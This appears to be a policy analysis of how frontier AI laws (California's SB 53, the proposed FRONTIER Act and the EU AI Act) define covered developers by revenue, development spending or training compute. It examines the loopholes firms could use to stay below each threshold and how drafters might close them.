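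In Ecuador, the tax authority compared companies' declared revenue with information from third parties and wrote to those that seemed to have declared too little. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that companies that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, and matched the authority's figure when the letter gave one. But the companies also reported 96 cents of additional costs for each additional dollar of revenue. A company that declared another $100m of sales would add only $4m to its taxable profit, but the full $100m would count towards a revenue threshold.

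Companies still hold down their reported revenue when a threshold gives them a reason. Spain's tax agency has a special unit that monitors companies reporting more than €6m in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that companies bunched just below €6m to avoid this monitoring. The bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, presumably because closer monitoring would find more there. A company below the threshold could expect that nobody would examine that paper trail.

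An AI developer with revenue near $500m is far larger than these Spanish companies and probably has auditors, lenders and investors who examine its sales. Its buyers may also be fairly easy to check. About 12,000 customers accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026, according to Sacra, so a regulator could verify much of the total from a sample of large accounts. A developer that sold mainly to individuals would be harder to check, because they rarely keep records of what they spend on subscriptions.

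### Accurate figures that mislead

Some developers would fall below a revenue threshold without hiding anything. A laboratory that has no product and raises $5bn from investors has no revenue, because investment does not count as a sale, but it could still afford to train a frontier model. In California it would then be an ordinary frontier developer and owe no transparency report until it made the model available to someone outside the company.

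Such a laboratory might earn interest. Accounts usually show interest separately from revenue unless the company is a bank, but SB 53 does not say whether "gross revenues" include it. If they do, and the interest rate is 4%, a laboratory with $12.5bn in the bank would earn $500m a year and could become a large developer from interest alone. The one with $5bn would earn $200m and remain below the threshold.

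A company might also keep its best models for its own use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether future frontier models should remain internal. The two companies would still count as large developers as long as they sold enough of their older models, but a company that sold little else would not count as one, however capable its internal models became.

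California requires the summaries of internal risk because the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out. But only large developers have to send them. If a company withdrew all its products because they had become too dangerous, its revenue could fall below $500m, and after a full calendar year below that level it would no longer have to send the summaries. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, so the state might first learn of a dangerous model after it had caused harm.

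A fast-growing firm can pass the revenue threshold months, though not years, before the law recognises it. Dina reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6bn, which implies about $380m in 2024. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, it would have treated Anthropic as below the $500m threshold all year. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) puts its revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.16bn, and Fortune (2026) reports that $787m of that came in the second quarter. Anthropic must have passed $500m in the spring, but the law would not have recognised this until January 2026.

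The practical loss might have been small in this case because Anthropic already published a safety framework voluntarily. A developer less willing to publish one could release several models in the same period.

Legislators could shorten the gap by counting revenue over any four consecutive quarters. Anthropic earned about $373m in the first quarter of 2025, which took its total for the four quarters to the end of March well above $500m. Under this test, it would have become a large developer about nine months earlier. A faster test could use annualised revenue. The two companies calculate this by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, although Anthropic treats monthly subscriptions separately. But a developer could lower that figure by holding back sales for four weeks, much as banks shrink their balance sheets at the end of December. A four-quarter total would reflect growth a little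 later but be much harder to manipulate.

A spending measure would cover laboratories that have no product and companies that don't release their models. The July FRONTIER Act includes one, but it also sets a minimum revenue for its framework and audit duties, so a laboratory that sold nothing could spend any amount and still avoid those duties.

### Low margins

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a firm can afford. If a benefit-sharing scheme takes 2% of revenue, two firms that each sell $1bn a year both owe $20m. That is 5% of the profit of a firm that makes $400m, but the entire profit of one that makes $20m. At that rate, Anthropic would have owed about $92m for 2025, when it had an operating loss of $8.06bn.

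A revenue charge can also fall on the same service twice. If a developer sells $6bn of model access to a cloud company, which resells it for $8bn, the two firms have combined revenues of $14bn, although customers paid only $8bn. If the developer sold directly to customers for $8bn, the charge would apply only to that $8bn. The scheme would therefore favour developers large enough to run their own sales and computing, unless it let the reseller deduct what it paid the developer.

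These objections matter much less for safety duties, because the cost of a safety framework does not grow with every sale. If the duties cost $5m a year, a developer at the California threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on them. That could still hurt a firm with very thin margins, but a firm that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay people to assess its risks.

For benefit-sharing, drafters could borrow Pakistan's approach and charge 10% of profit or 1% of revenue, whichever is larger. Firm A would owe $400m on its $4bn profit. If it moved $3bn to an affiliate outside the scheme, the profit charge would fall to $100m, but it would still owe $200m on its revenue. Even at 1%, an honest firm with sales of $1bn and a profit of $10m would owe its entire profit, so the revenue rate would have to be low enough for the least profitable firms the scheme was meant to cover.

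## Spending on AI development

A duty triggered by development spending can apply to a well-funded laboratory that has no product and would therefore fall below a revenue threshold. Reinvesting earnings in development can postpone a profit-based duty for years, but it brings a firm closer to a spending threshold.

### Why regulate the spender

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models, and that a company's research spending could determine whether it is covered. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1bn on developing advanced general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they note that legislators could count spending on computing alone.

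They think a test based on the model goes out of date too quickly. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the same month OpenAI released a preview of o1, which does extra computing on each question before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. The size of either model would not have mattered under a test based on OpenAI's spending.

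Nobody knows how training methods will change next. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than those methods do, and a legislator with no technical background can follow it. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the list includes five to ten American firms.

Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government could use, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would pass a compute threshold alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. American law often regulates banks by size, because their products change quickly and a lapse in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after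 a pill leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous.

A dollar threshold also goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold comes to $3bn over three years, and a year later the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act set the bill's top tier at $10bn over three years. Falling costs create the opposite problem, because a developer may eventually do for $500m what now takes $1bn. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a spending test would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier. They think the biggest spenders would still need their own rules, and admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

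### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The bill's sponsors at first used revenue alone, not spending. Under their June 2026 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a company needed more than $50m in revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500m to count as a large one. A laboratory with no sales would have had no duties as a frontier developer, whatever it trained.

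The July bill removed the revenue minimum for the basic duties and added a spending test for the heavier ones. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" would help spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office.

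Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50m and development spending of at least $1bn over the preceding 36 months. It counts as very large if they had revenue above $5bn and spending of at least $10bn.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and pay an outsider to check each year that it follows the framework. A very large developer must also hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier reports every six months, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

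Averaged over three years, the lower spending threshold is about $333m a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and the upper threshold is about $3.3bn. The lower revenue minimum averages less than $17m a year. Few companies that spend $1bn on AI over three years will have less revenue than that, unless they are purely research laboratories, so spending will usually determine whether a company reaches the middle tier.

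*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a much lower spending threshold. It would cover a developer that spent at least $100m on training AI models in the past year and has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, as in earlier examples, 10²⁶ operations cost about $83m. Training one such model would therefore bring a developer close to ARI's spending threshold, so that threshold would exempt few of the firms that meet the compute threshold, though it would exempt more as computing gets cheaper.

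The proposals can give different results for the same firm. Each developer in this table has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and spends at least $100m a year on training.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Development spending in the last three years | June draft | July bill | ARI | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | None | $1bn, $4bn, $7bn | Not covered | Basic duties only | Covered | Covered |
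| Small seller | $600m | $0.3bn each year | Large | Basic duties only | Covered | Not covered |
| Firm A | $20bn | $2bn, $3bn, $6bn | Large | Very large | Covered | Covered |

The research laboratory spends more than Firm A but has fewer duties under the July bill, because the upper tiers also require revenue. King calls this a loophole and would let either spending or revenue trigger the top tier.

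The bill requires the 36-month totals to be checked on the first day of every month. Suppose Firm A spent nothing before those three years, spread each year's spending evenly, and always had enough revenue. Its total would reach $1bn halfway through the first year and $10bn at the end of October in the third. It would qualify as very large on 1 November, two months earlier than under a test based on calendar years.

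Firm A would then find it hard to leave the top tier. At the end of the fourth year, the window would still contain $9bn from the second and third years, so Firm A would have to cut its annual spending from $6bn to less than $1bn. If the test instead measured one year at a time against the same average rate, a cut to just under $3.3bn would be enough. A long window makes a brief spending cut nearly useless for escaping the duty.

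But a long window also delays coverage of new companies. A new company that spends $4bn a year passes the $1bn line in three months but takes two and a half years to reach $10bn. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause about planned spending would cover it from the start. The company could understate its plans, although its computing contracts and the budget it showed investors would probably reveal that it had.

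The official in charge could raise the spending thresholds but not lower them. In doing so, the official would have to consider inflation, changes in the cost of training, and more efficient chips and algorithms. Inflation is a reason to raise a threshold, but greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower it. If better methods halved the cost of building a dangerous model, a developer could do work that now costs $10bn for $5bn and stay in the middle tier.

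### Spending, whatever the accounts show

The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how a firm treats them in its financial or tax accounts.

Suppose a developer pays $12bn for chips to use only for training. If it expects them to last five years, its accounts show a cost of $2.4bn a year, or $7.2bn over three years. If it assumes six years, the three-year cost falls to $6bn. Either way, the developer would fall below a $10bn trigger based on those accounting costs. Under the bill, the whole $12bn should count when the developer pays, however long it expects the chips to last.

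Under the same wording, Firm A's latest development spending is $6bn, even if its accounts spread the cost over several years. Tax deductions don't change this figure either, so a developer cannot raise or lower it by using a country's special tax rules for research or equipment.

Renting is harder to deal with. If the developer rents the same chips for five years at the same total price, it pays $2.4bn a year, and only $7.2bn falls within any 36-month period. The firm really does pay the money later, so this isn't an accounting choice. A regulator could count the full contract at signing, but people don't usually say that a firm has incurred five years' rent on the first day. In practice, rented chips often cost more, and a developer that keeps adding contracts will pass $10bn anyway.

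Auditors check a company's published research costs. But because the drafters separated the measure from the accounts, the company calculates the total only for this law, and auditors have no reason to check it. Companies could therefore under-report their development spending, as French employers under-reported their headcount.

### What counts as development

The reported cost of an AI model can depend heavily on what it includes. DeepSeek's V3 model is widely said to have had a budget of $6m, but Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that this excludes the computing used to train R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. The $6m figure may be accurate for what it covers, but it is a poor guide to what a company would need to spend to produce V3 from scratch.

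Firm A could give similarly different answers. Suppose all of its latest $6bn went towards its newest model, as follows:

- $0.1bn on the final training run
- $3.4bn on data, experiments, abandoned runs and models that helped to train the final one
- $0.5bn on security and safety testing
- $2bn on staff for the rest of the work

A press report might put the model's cost at $100m. Casper and colleagues would count all the technical costs that led to the model, including abandoned runs, but not labour. They would also let a developer exclude work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. If all the security and safety testing qualified for this exclusion, their total would be $3.5bn. The July bill seems to count the full $6bn, since its definition is not limited to technical costs and explicitly includes security and evaluation.

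If an experiment helps to produce three different models, a regulator that measures the cost of each model has to divide the experiment's cost between them. Casper and colleagues accept that there will always be some doubt about how to do this for basic research. The July bill avoids this problem by adding up everything the company spends on AI development.

A company-wide total also closes a loophole that Casper and colleagues describe. They would not count the cost of free, openly available models that a developer builds on. A developer could therefore release a half-trained model to the public, finish training it, and count only the cost of the second half. To prevent this, they suggest counting any model the developer itself released recently, for example within the previous six months. The July bill would count both halves because the developer paid for both. But if the developer paid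 another company $5m for a model's answers to help train its own, only the $5m would count, even if the other company's model had cost $1bn to train.

The most obvious way for a firm to lower its total spending on AI development is to classify some of that spending as something else. Suppose $1.5bn of Firm A's three-year total of $11bn pays for engineers who investigate faults that customers report and study how people use the model. Their work keeps the product running and also produces data for training the next model. If Firm A classifies all $1.5bn as product support, its total falls to $9.5bn and it leaves the top tier, even though the same people are still doing the same work.

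The bill's wording limits this a little, because changes to the model itself should count as fine-tuning or modification even if a customer asked for them. But a firm could still reasonably describe plenty of other work either way, such as collecting feedback or building software tools.

Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a different kind of evasion, in which a developer splits its research among several companies so that none reaches the threshold. They argue that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that bad-faith evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They are probably right about splitting a company, since outsiders would notice a new laboratory with billions of dollars to spend. Relabelling spending is harder to notice because it creates no new company and outsiders see only a slightly lower total.

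A developer that breaks the verification rules could owe up to $1m per violation per day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If Firm A belonged in the top tier but went a year without hiring a verifier, a single continuing violation could cost it up to $365m, or about 9% of its annual profit. The regulator would first have to show that the $1.5bn was development spending.

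Firms also have reasons to do the opposite and label spending as research. US tax law offers a credit for research, so a firm's tax advisers usually want to classify as much work as possible as research. Investors also watch gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. If Firm A moved $1.5bn from research to the cost of serving customers in one year, its gross margin would fall by 7.5 percentage points.

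Neither pressure helps much if the firm can classify the same spending one way for investors or the tax authority and another way for the safety regulator. The regulator should require the firm to explain every difference between its reported development spending and the research costs in its audited accounts. It could do the same with the tax return. Some differences would be innocent. For example, the tax credit generally excludes research done abroad. But a firm that claimed a research credit for an engineer's salary would struggle to convince the regulator that the engineer did only product support.

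Whether to count safety spending is a harder choice. The July bill counts security and evaluation, so a developer with a total of $10.2bn could leave the top tier by cutting just over $200m of safety testing. Casper and colleagues' exemption would remove that incentive, but developers could misuse it by labelling commercial work as safety work. The two overlap, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check. For a threshold as high as $10bn, counting everything is probably still better. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would find it easier to stretch the definition of safety than to dismiss its safety staff, and cutting tests would move it out of the top tier only if its spending were just above the threshold.

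### What the computing cost

The $11bn total has so far left out the $30bn that Firm A paid for its chips, which is correct only if Firm A uses them solely to answer customers' questions. If it used them for training a third of the time, $10bn of the price could count as development spending, which would be enough by itself to meet the top tier's spending test.

It isn't clear from the bill how to divide the cost of equipment with two uses. When Firm A buys the chips, nobody knows how it will use them over the next five years. The firm could forecast that training will take 10% of the chips' time, count $3bn as development spending, and later use them mostly for training. A regulator could correct the figure each month from records of how the chips were used, but it would then be measuring computing as much as spending.

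The price of computing also varies between developers. Suppose two developers each use a billion chip-hours for training over three years. One rents chips at the market price of $3 an hour and spends $3bn. The other belongs to a group that designs its own chips and runs them for $1 an hour, so the group spends $1bn. Measured by spending, the second looks a third the size of the first, though both did the same amount of training. The second hasn't manipulated the measure, because it really does spend less.

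An artificially low price between affiliates would not lower the total, because the July bill counts affiliates together. A developer might lower it by paying an outside supplier partly in shares. Suppose an unaffiliated cloud company charges the developer $1 an hour instead of $3 for a billion hours, and takes the other $2bn in newly issued shares. The developer's cash spending falls from $3bn to $1bn. A regulator could argue that the shares are an amount "paid", and accounting rules generally treat shares given to a supplier as a cost, but the bill's definition does not mention them. The two companies could also hide the exchange by signing separate contracts, one for cheap computing and one for cheap shares. The regulator would then have to show that the contracts were part of the same deal and work out what the shares were worth.

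A better rule would value computing at the market price, however the developer obtained it. Casper and colleagues already suggest using market value to estimate how much computing went into answers that a developer bought from another company's model. If regulators priced in-house and discounted chips at market rates, each developer in these examples would be counted as spending $3bn. Regulators would still need to know how many chip-hours each developer used, which its invoices might not show but its data-centre records should.

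## Training compute

Two developers that do the same amount of training have the same operation count, even if one pays $3 an hour for its chips and the other pays $1. A firm's accounting methods don't affect the count either, but the regulator's choice of which operations to include does. Firm A is above California's threshold if later training is included, and below it if only the main run is.

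### Estimating the number of operations

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, which is another name for its weights. Developers feed it text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training compute is therefore roughly

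*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Suppose Firm A's model has a trillion parameters and its main run used 15 trillion tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that leading models seemed to use about that many tokens. The formula gives 0.9×10²⁶ operations. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number in use.

The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the time they ran, and by their utilisation, which is the share of that top speed that went into useful work. Chips lose the rest to faults and to waiting for data. If Firm A ran 10,000 chips with a top speed of 2.5×10¹⁵ operations a second for nine million seconds (104 days), at 40% utilisation, then

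10,000 × 2.5×10¹⁵ × 9,000,000 × 0.4 = 0.9×10²⁶

A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, but it may have to rely on the developer's figure for utilisation. Firm A's main run and later training took 139 days in total. At 40% utilisation, that amounts to 1.2×10²⁶ operations, but at 33% it is 0.99×10²⁶, just below California's threshold. A regulator could check the developer's figure against the formula, but it would need the power to obtain the parameter and token counts, which many developers keep secret.

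The two methods can also give different totals when everyone is honest. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations to every six. The formula would still give 0.9×10²⁶ for Firm A's main run, but the firm's chips would have performed 1.2×10²⁶ operations before any later training began. Casper and colleagues would count every operation the chips performed, including multiplications by zero that had no effect on the result.

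### Why legislators chose it

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. Compute is useful mainly because it tracks a model's ability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how accurately the model predicts text. Models that predict text better also tend to perform better on other tasks, including dangerous ones.

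A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can help verify the figure without seeing the developer's methods. Tests of a model's capabilities come later and cost more. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that a model will pass that threshold.

Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game because, for a given design and training method, using less of it generally produces a weaker and safer model. A developer that changes its method may be able to use less compute without making the model less capable.

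They would use the threshold to decide which models a regulator hears about and examines, and would generally base a model's required safeguards on that examination. This also weakens the incentive to game the threshold. If crossing it means a notification and some tests rather than a year's delay, Firm A has less reason to redesign its training to avoid it.

### What goes into the count

Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They point out that scaling laws describe that stage, and that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, or up to about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Companies that build on a model may also fine-tune it many times, and remeasuring its compute each time would be impractical.

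The 1% figure is a weak basis for a rule now that developers do much more training after the main run to improve reasoning. Firm A's later training uses a third as much compute as its main run. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A rule that ignored later training would also be easy to game, because the two stages use the same basic operations. Firm A could stop its main run at 0.5×10²⁶ operations, do the other 0.7×10²⁶ as "later training", and report less than half of the total.

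The EU's rule refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, this includes pre-training (the main run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a machine). The recital covers work done "prior to deployment", so if a developer releases a model early and keeps training it, it is somewhat unclear whether the later training counts.

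Guidelines for counting training compute differ most on work that contributes to a model indirectly. Casper and colleagues compare their own seven principles with a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines. All three allow reasonable estimates. The Commission's draft and the seven principles include the compute used to prepare data and to train a teacher model, whose answers a developer uses to train another model. The Forum's brief excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

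Suppose Firm A also spent 0.1×10²⁶ operations on generating synthetic data, 0.5×10²⁶ on a teacher model and 0.2×10²⁶ on a run it abandoned. The totals below are in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| Work | Operations | Main run only | EU recital and draft guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0.9 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later training | 0.3 | No | Counts | Counts |
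| Synthetic data | 0.1 | No | Counts | Counts |
| Teacher model | 0.5 | No | Counts | Counts |
| Abandoned run | 0.2 | No | Doubtful | Counts |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 or 2.0 | 2.0 |

Casper and colleagues' exemption for safety work, which covers training a model to refuse criminal requests, would hardly matter here because Firm A's total would be 1.7×10²⁶ even without any of its later training.

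Developers can learn from abandoned work even though none of it ends up in the released model. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model side by side, at 0.4×10²⁶ operations each, and keeps the best. It has used 1.2×10²⁶ operations, but if discarded versions don't count, it reports only 0.4×10²⁶. Between them, the earlier rulebooks recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations, and Casper and colleagues think this would let developers hide a substantial part of their work.

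They leave out free, open models partly because records of how others produced them are often unreliable, and partly because anybody can start from the same models. A firm that takes an open model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations and adds 0.2×10²⁶ of its own would report only the 0.2×10²⁶. That is reasonable if the extra training changes little, but a modest amount of further work can sometimes change what a very capable model can do. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, had a second threshold for anyone who spent more than $10m fine-tuning a model already above 10²⁶ operations and used at least 3×10²⁵ operations to do so. The firm in this example would have fallen below that threshold because it added only 2×10²⁵.

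A developer can also lower its count by changing what it buys. Human-written text is expensive but adds no operations to the count, so Firm A could replace its synthetic data with human writing and remove 0.1×10²⁶ from its total, though a spending measure would include the purchase. If it bought answers from another company's model instead, it would have to estimate the operations used to generate them. At the prices in earlier examples, $5m of answers represents about 0.06×10²⁶ operations, which excludes the compute used to train the other company's model.

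No definition will settle all of this in advance, so developers would also have to list each activity and show how they calculated its compute. This would go in the report that Casper and colleagues would have them write to justify their exemptions. Firm A would have to list the teacher model and explain why it was or was not part of the project. The regulator would at least know what to ask about, and could more easily prove that an omission was a false statement.

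### Getting the same ability from less training

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can lower a model's training compute without making it less capable. The paper discusses the EU's threshold and an American executive order whose threshold was 10²⁶ operations. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the state laws use the same number.

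If the rule ignores fine-tuning, the simplest technique is to fine-tune a model that starts out below the threshold. To separate minor adjustments from disguised retraining, Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. Because random variation can change a model's measured error by about 1%, they required a 2% improvement, which takes 14.4% more compute according to one well-known scaling law. They round this up to 15% and would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds that share of the original training compute. This would exempt most people who adapt open models. The website Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama by the end of 2024.

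The 15% rule would create another threshold that firms could stay just below. After a main run of 0.9×10²⁶ operations, Firm A could do another 0.13×10²⁶ and still report 0.9×10²⁶, but with 0.14×10²⁶ it would have to report 1.04×10²⁶. California's statute has no such threshold for later training, which it counts from the first operation. The 15% figure is also only a rough guide to which changes matter. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some methods have drastically improved a model's performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

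Reusing earlier models can save much more compute. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. Related methods use an existing model to guide one that may eventually surpass it, or start a new model from what an old one has learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about ten times, but the evidence varies a lot. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Some of the support for the tenfold figure comes from models about ten times smaller than the ones they learned from, but their smaller size does not show that they performed as well.

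A firm could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a smaller model that learned from it. California's law partly prevents this. Training the teacher makes the firm a frontier developer even if it releases nothing, so it must report critical safety incidents and, if its revenue is high enough, publish a safety framework. But the law requires a report at release only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unless the teacher's operations count towards the smaller model, the firm could sell that model without publishing a report.

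Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every model whose teacher was above the threshold. That would also cover firms that use another firm's model as the teacher, which California's law could miss entirely. But a small team could hardly carry out the duties of a frontier laboratory, and only six people built Orca, a model that learned from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Such a team might not know it had those duties, because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used to train their models. The other proposal is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that use these methods, to 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU.

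In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger one. Because part of the new model is already trained, it needs less training than a model of the same size built from scratch. Estimates of the compute saved range from 20% to 76%. The EU's cumulative rule would probably count both stages, which would stop a developer from reporting only the second, but it would not adjust for the compute saved. If expansion halved the compute that Firm A needed, its true total would be 0.6×10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 0.5×10²⁶ for expanded models, or to 0.2×10²⁶ to allow for the largest savings.

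The fourth technique moves compute from training to use. A model can produce many answers to a question and select the best, or work through a problem at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

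They proposed converting the extra computing used to answer requests into its training equivalent and adding it to the training total. By their estimate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but used 1,000 times the normal computing on each request would count as if it had taken 10²⁶. They doubted that many firms would do this to avoid a threshold, because it makes every answer more expensive. Developers have since widely adopted the technique for commercial reasons, to make their models better at reasoning. The expense is therefore no longer a reason to assume that a model below the threshold is weak.

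The conversion would be very hard to apply. The amount of computing a model uses depends partly on its customers, who can let it work for longer or ask it the same question a thousand times and keep the best answer. The developer cannot know that amount before release, so the measure would lose one of its main advantages. A regulator could use the maximum that the developer's own service allows, but there is no such maximum once the developer publishes the model's weights.

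Governments could also regulate the computers. The revoked executive order had a second threshold for data centres that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to 40,000 of Firm A's chips at top speed. Such a data centre could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The same computers can train a model or run it, so moving work from training to use would not take the owner below the threshold. But a large data centre may only answer customers' questions with an ordinary model, so a regulator could not tell from capacity alone which models deserve attention.

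### Gaming and drift

Ordinary progress also lets developers train capable models with less compute than a fixed threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a competitor could match Firm A's model with 0.6×10²⁶ operations next year and 0.3×10²⁶ the year after. Heim and Koessler regard such gains as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention. Developers would pursue them even without AI laws, because training costs less and smaller models are cheaper to run.

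Distillation or model expansion is therefore poor evidence of gaming. A plan that changed because of the threshold would be better evidence. If Firm A's engineers had scheduled 1.2×10²⁶ operations, and its managers cut this to 0.99×10²⁶ after reading legal advice, internal documents would probably show it. A regulator could punish that, but a penalty for intent would not apply to a competitor that honestly reached the same ability with half the compute, even though its model could be just as dangerous.

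Proposals to adjust the threshold for each compute-saving technique would, in effect, replace the number of operations a developer performed with the number it would have needed to train an equally good model from scratch. The second number is probably a better indicator of danger, but it isn't recorded in data-centre logs, so someone would have to estimate it from experiments. A developer could then dispute whether a technique had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 or 10. The law would also have to name each technique, and new ones would come into use before legislators knew about them.

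Regulators could instead lower the threshold regularly as training becomes more efficient. But Heim and Koessler also find reasons to raise it, for example if experience shows that models above it are mostly harmless, or if cheaper computing brings many small firms into scope. The number of models above a fixed threshold can change quickly. At the end of 2024, about 20 known models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and none exceeded 10²⁶, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would use 16 times as much compute after two years.

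Under European law, training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below that threshold. This power works equally well against gaming and drift, because the Commission doesn't have to show why the model took so little compute. Caputo doubts that it will matter much in practice. The Commission has limited staff, and it can watch a few famous companies more easily than a large field in which many firms build highly capable models by different methods. In such a field, officials would probably fall back on the threshold because it is unambiguous.

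In early 2025, when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with the results of larger main training runs, Caputo argued that laws based on compute might become less effective as developers turned to other methods. He included US chip export controls, which also rely on the link between scale and ability. Total training compute has kept growing. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

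If he is right, the leading models are at ten times California's threshold. By Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, reusing earlier models could at best bring a leading model down to the threshold. Moving computing from training to use could reduce training compute further, but each answer would then take more computing. Drift and gaming matter more for developers a year or two behind, whose models need much less compute to match what the leading ones could do recently.

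### Anthropic's bill and the 10²⁵ threshold

A lower threshold would cover more of those developers. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. It proposed that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

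On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Sacks attacked it as too broad. The draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, and he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

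He returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, so developers of much less capable systems would have to follow rules meant for the most advanced ones. Large laboratories could absorb the cost of complying more easily, which would help them against smaller competitors.

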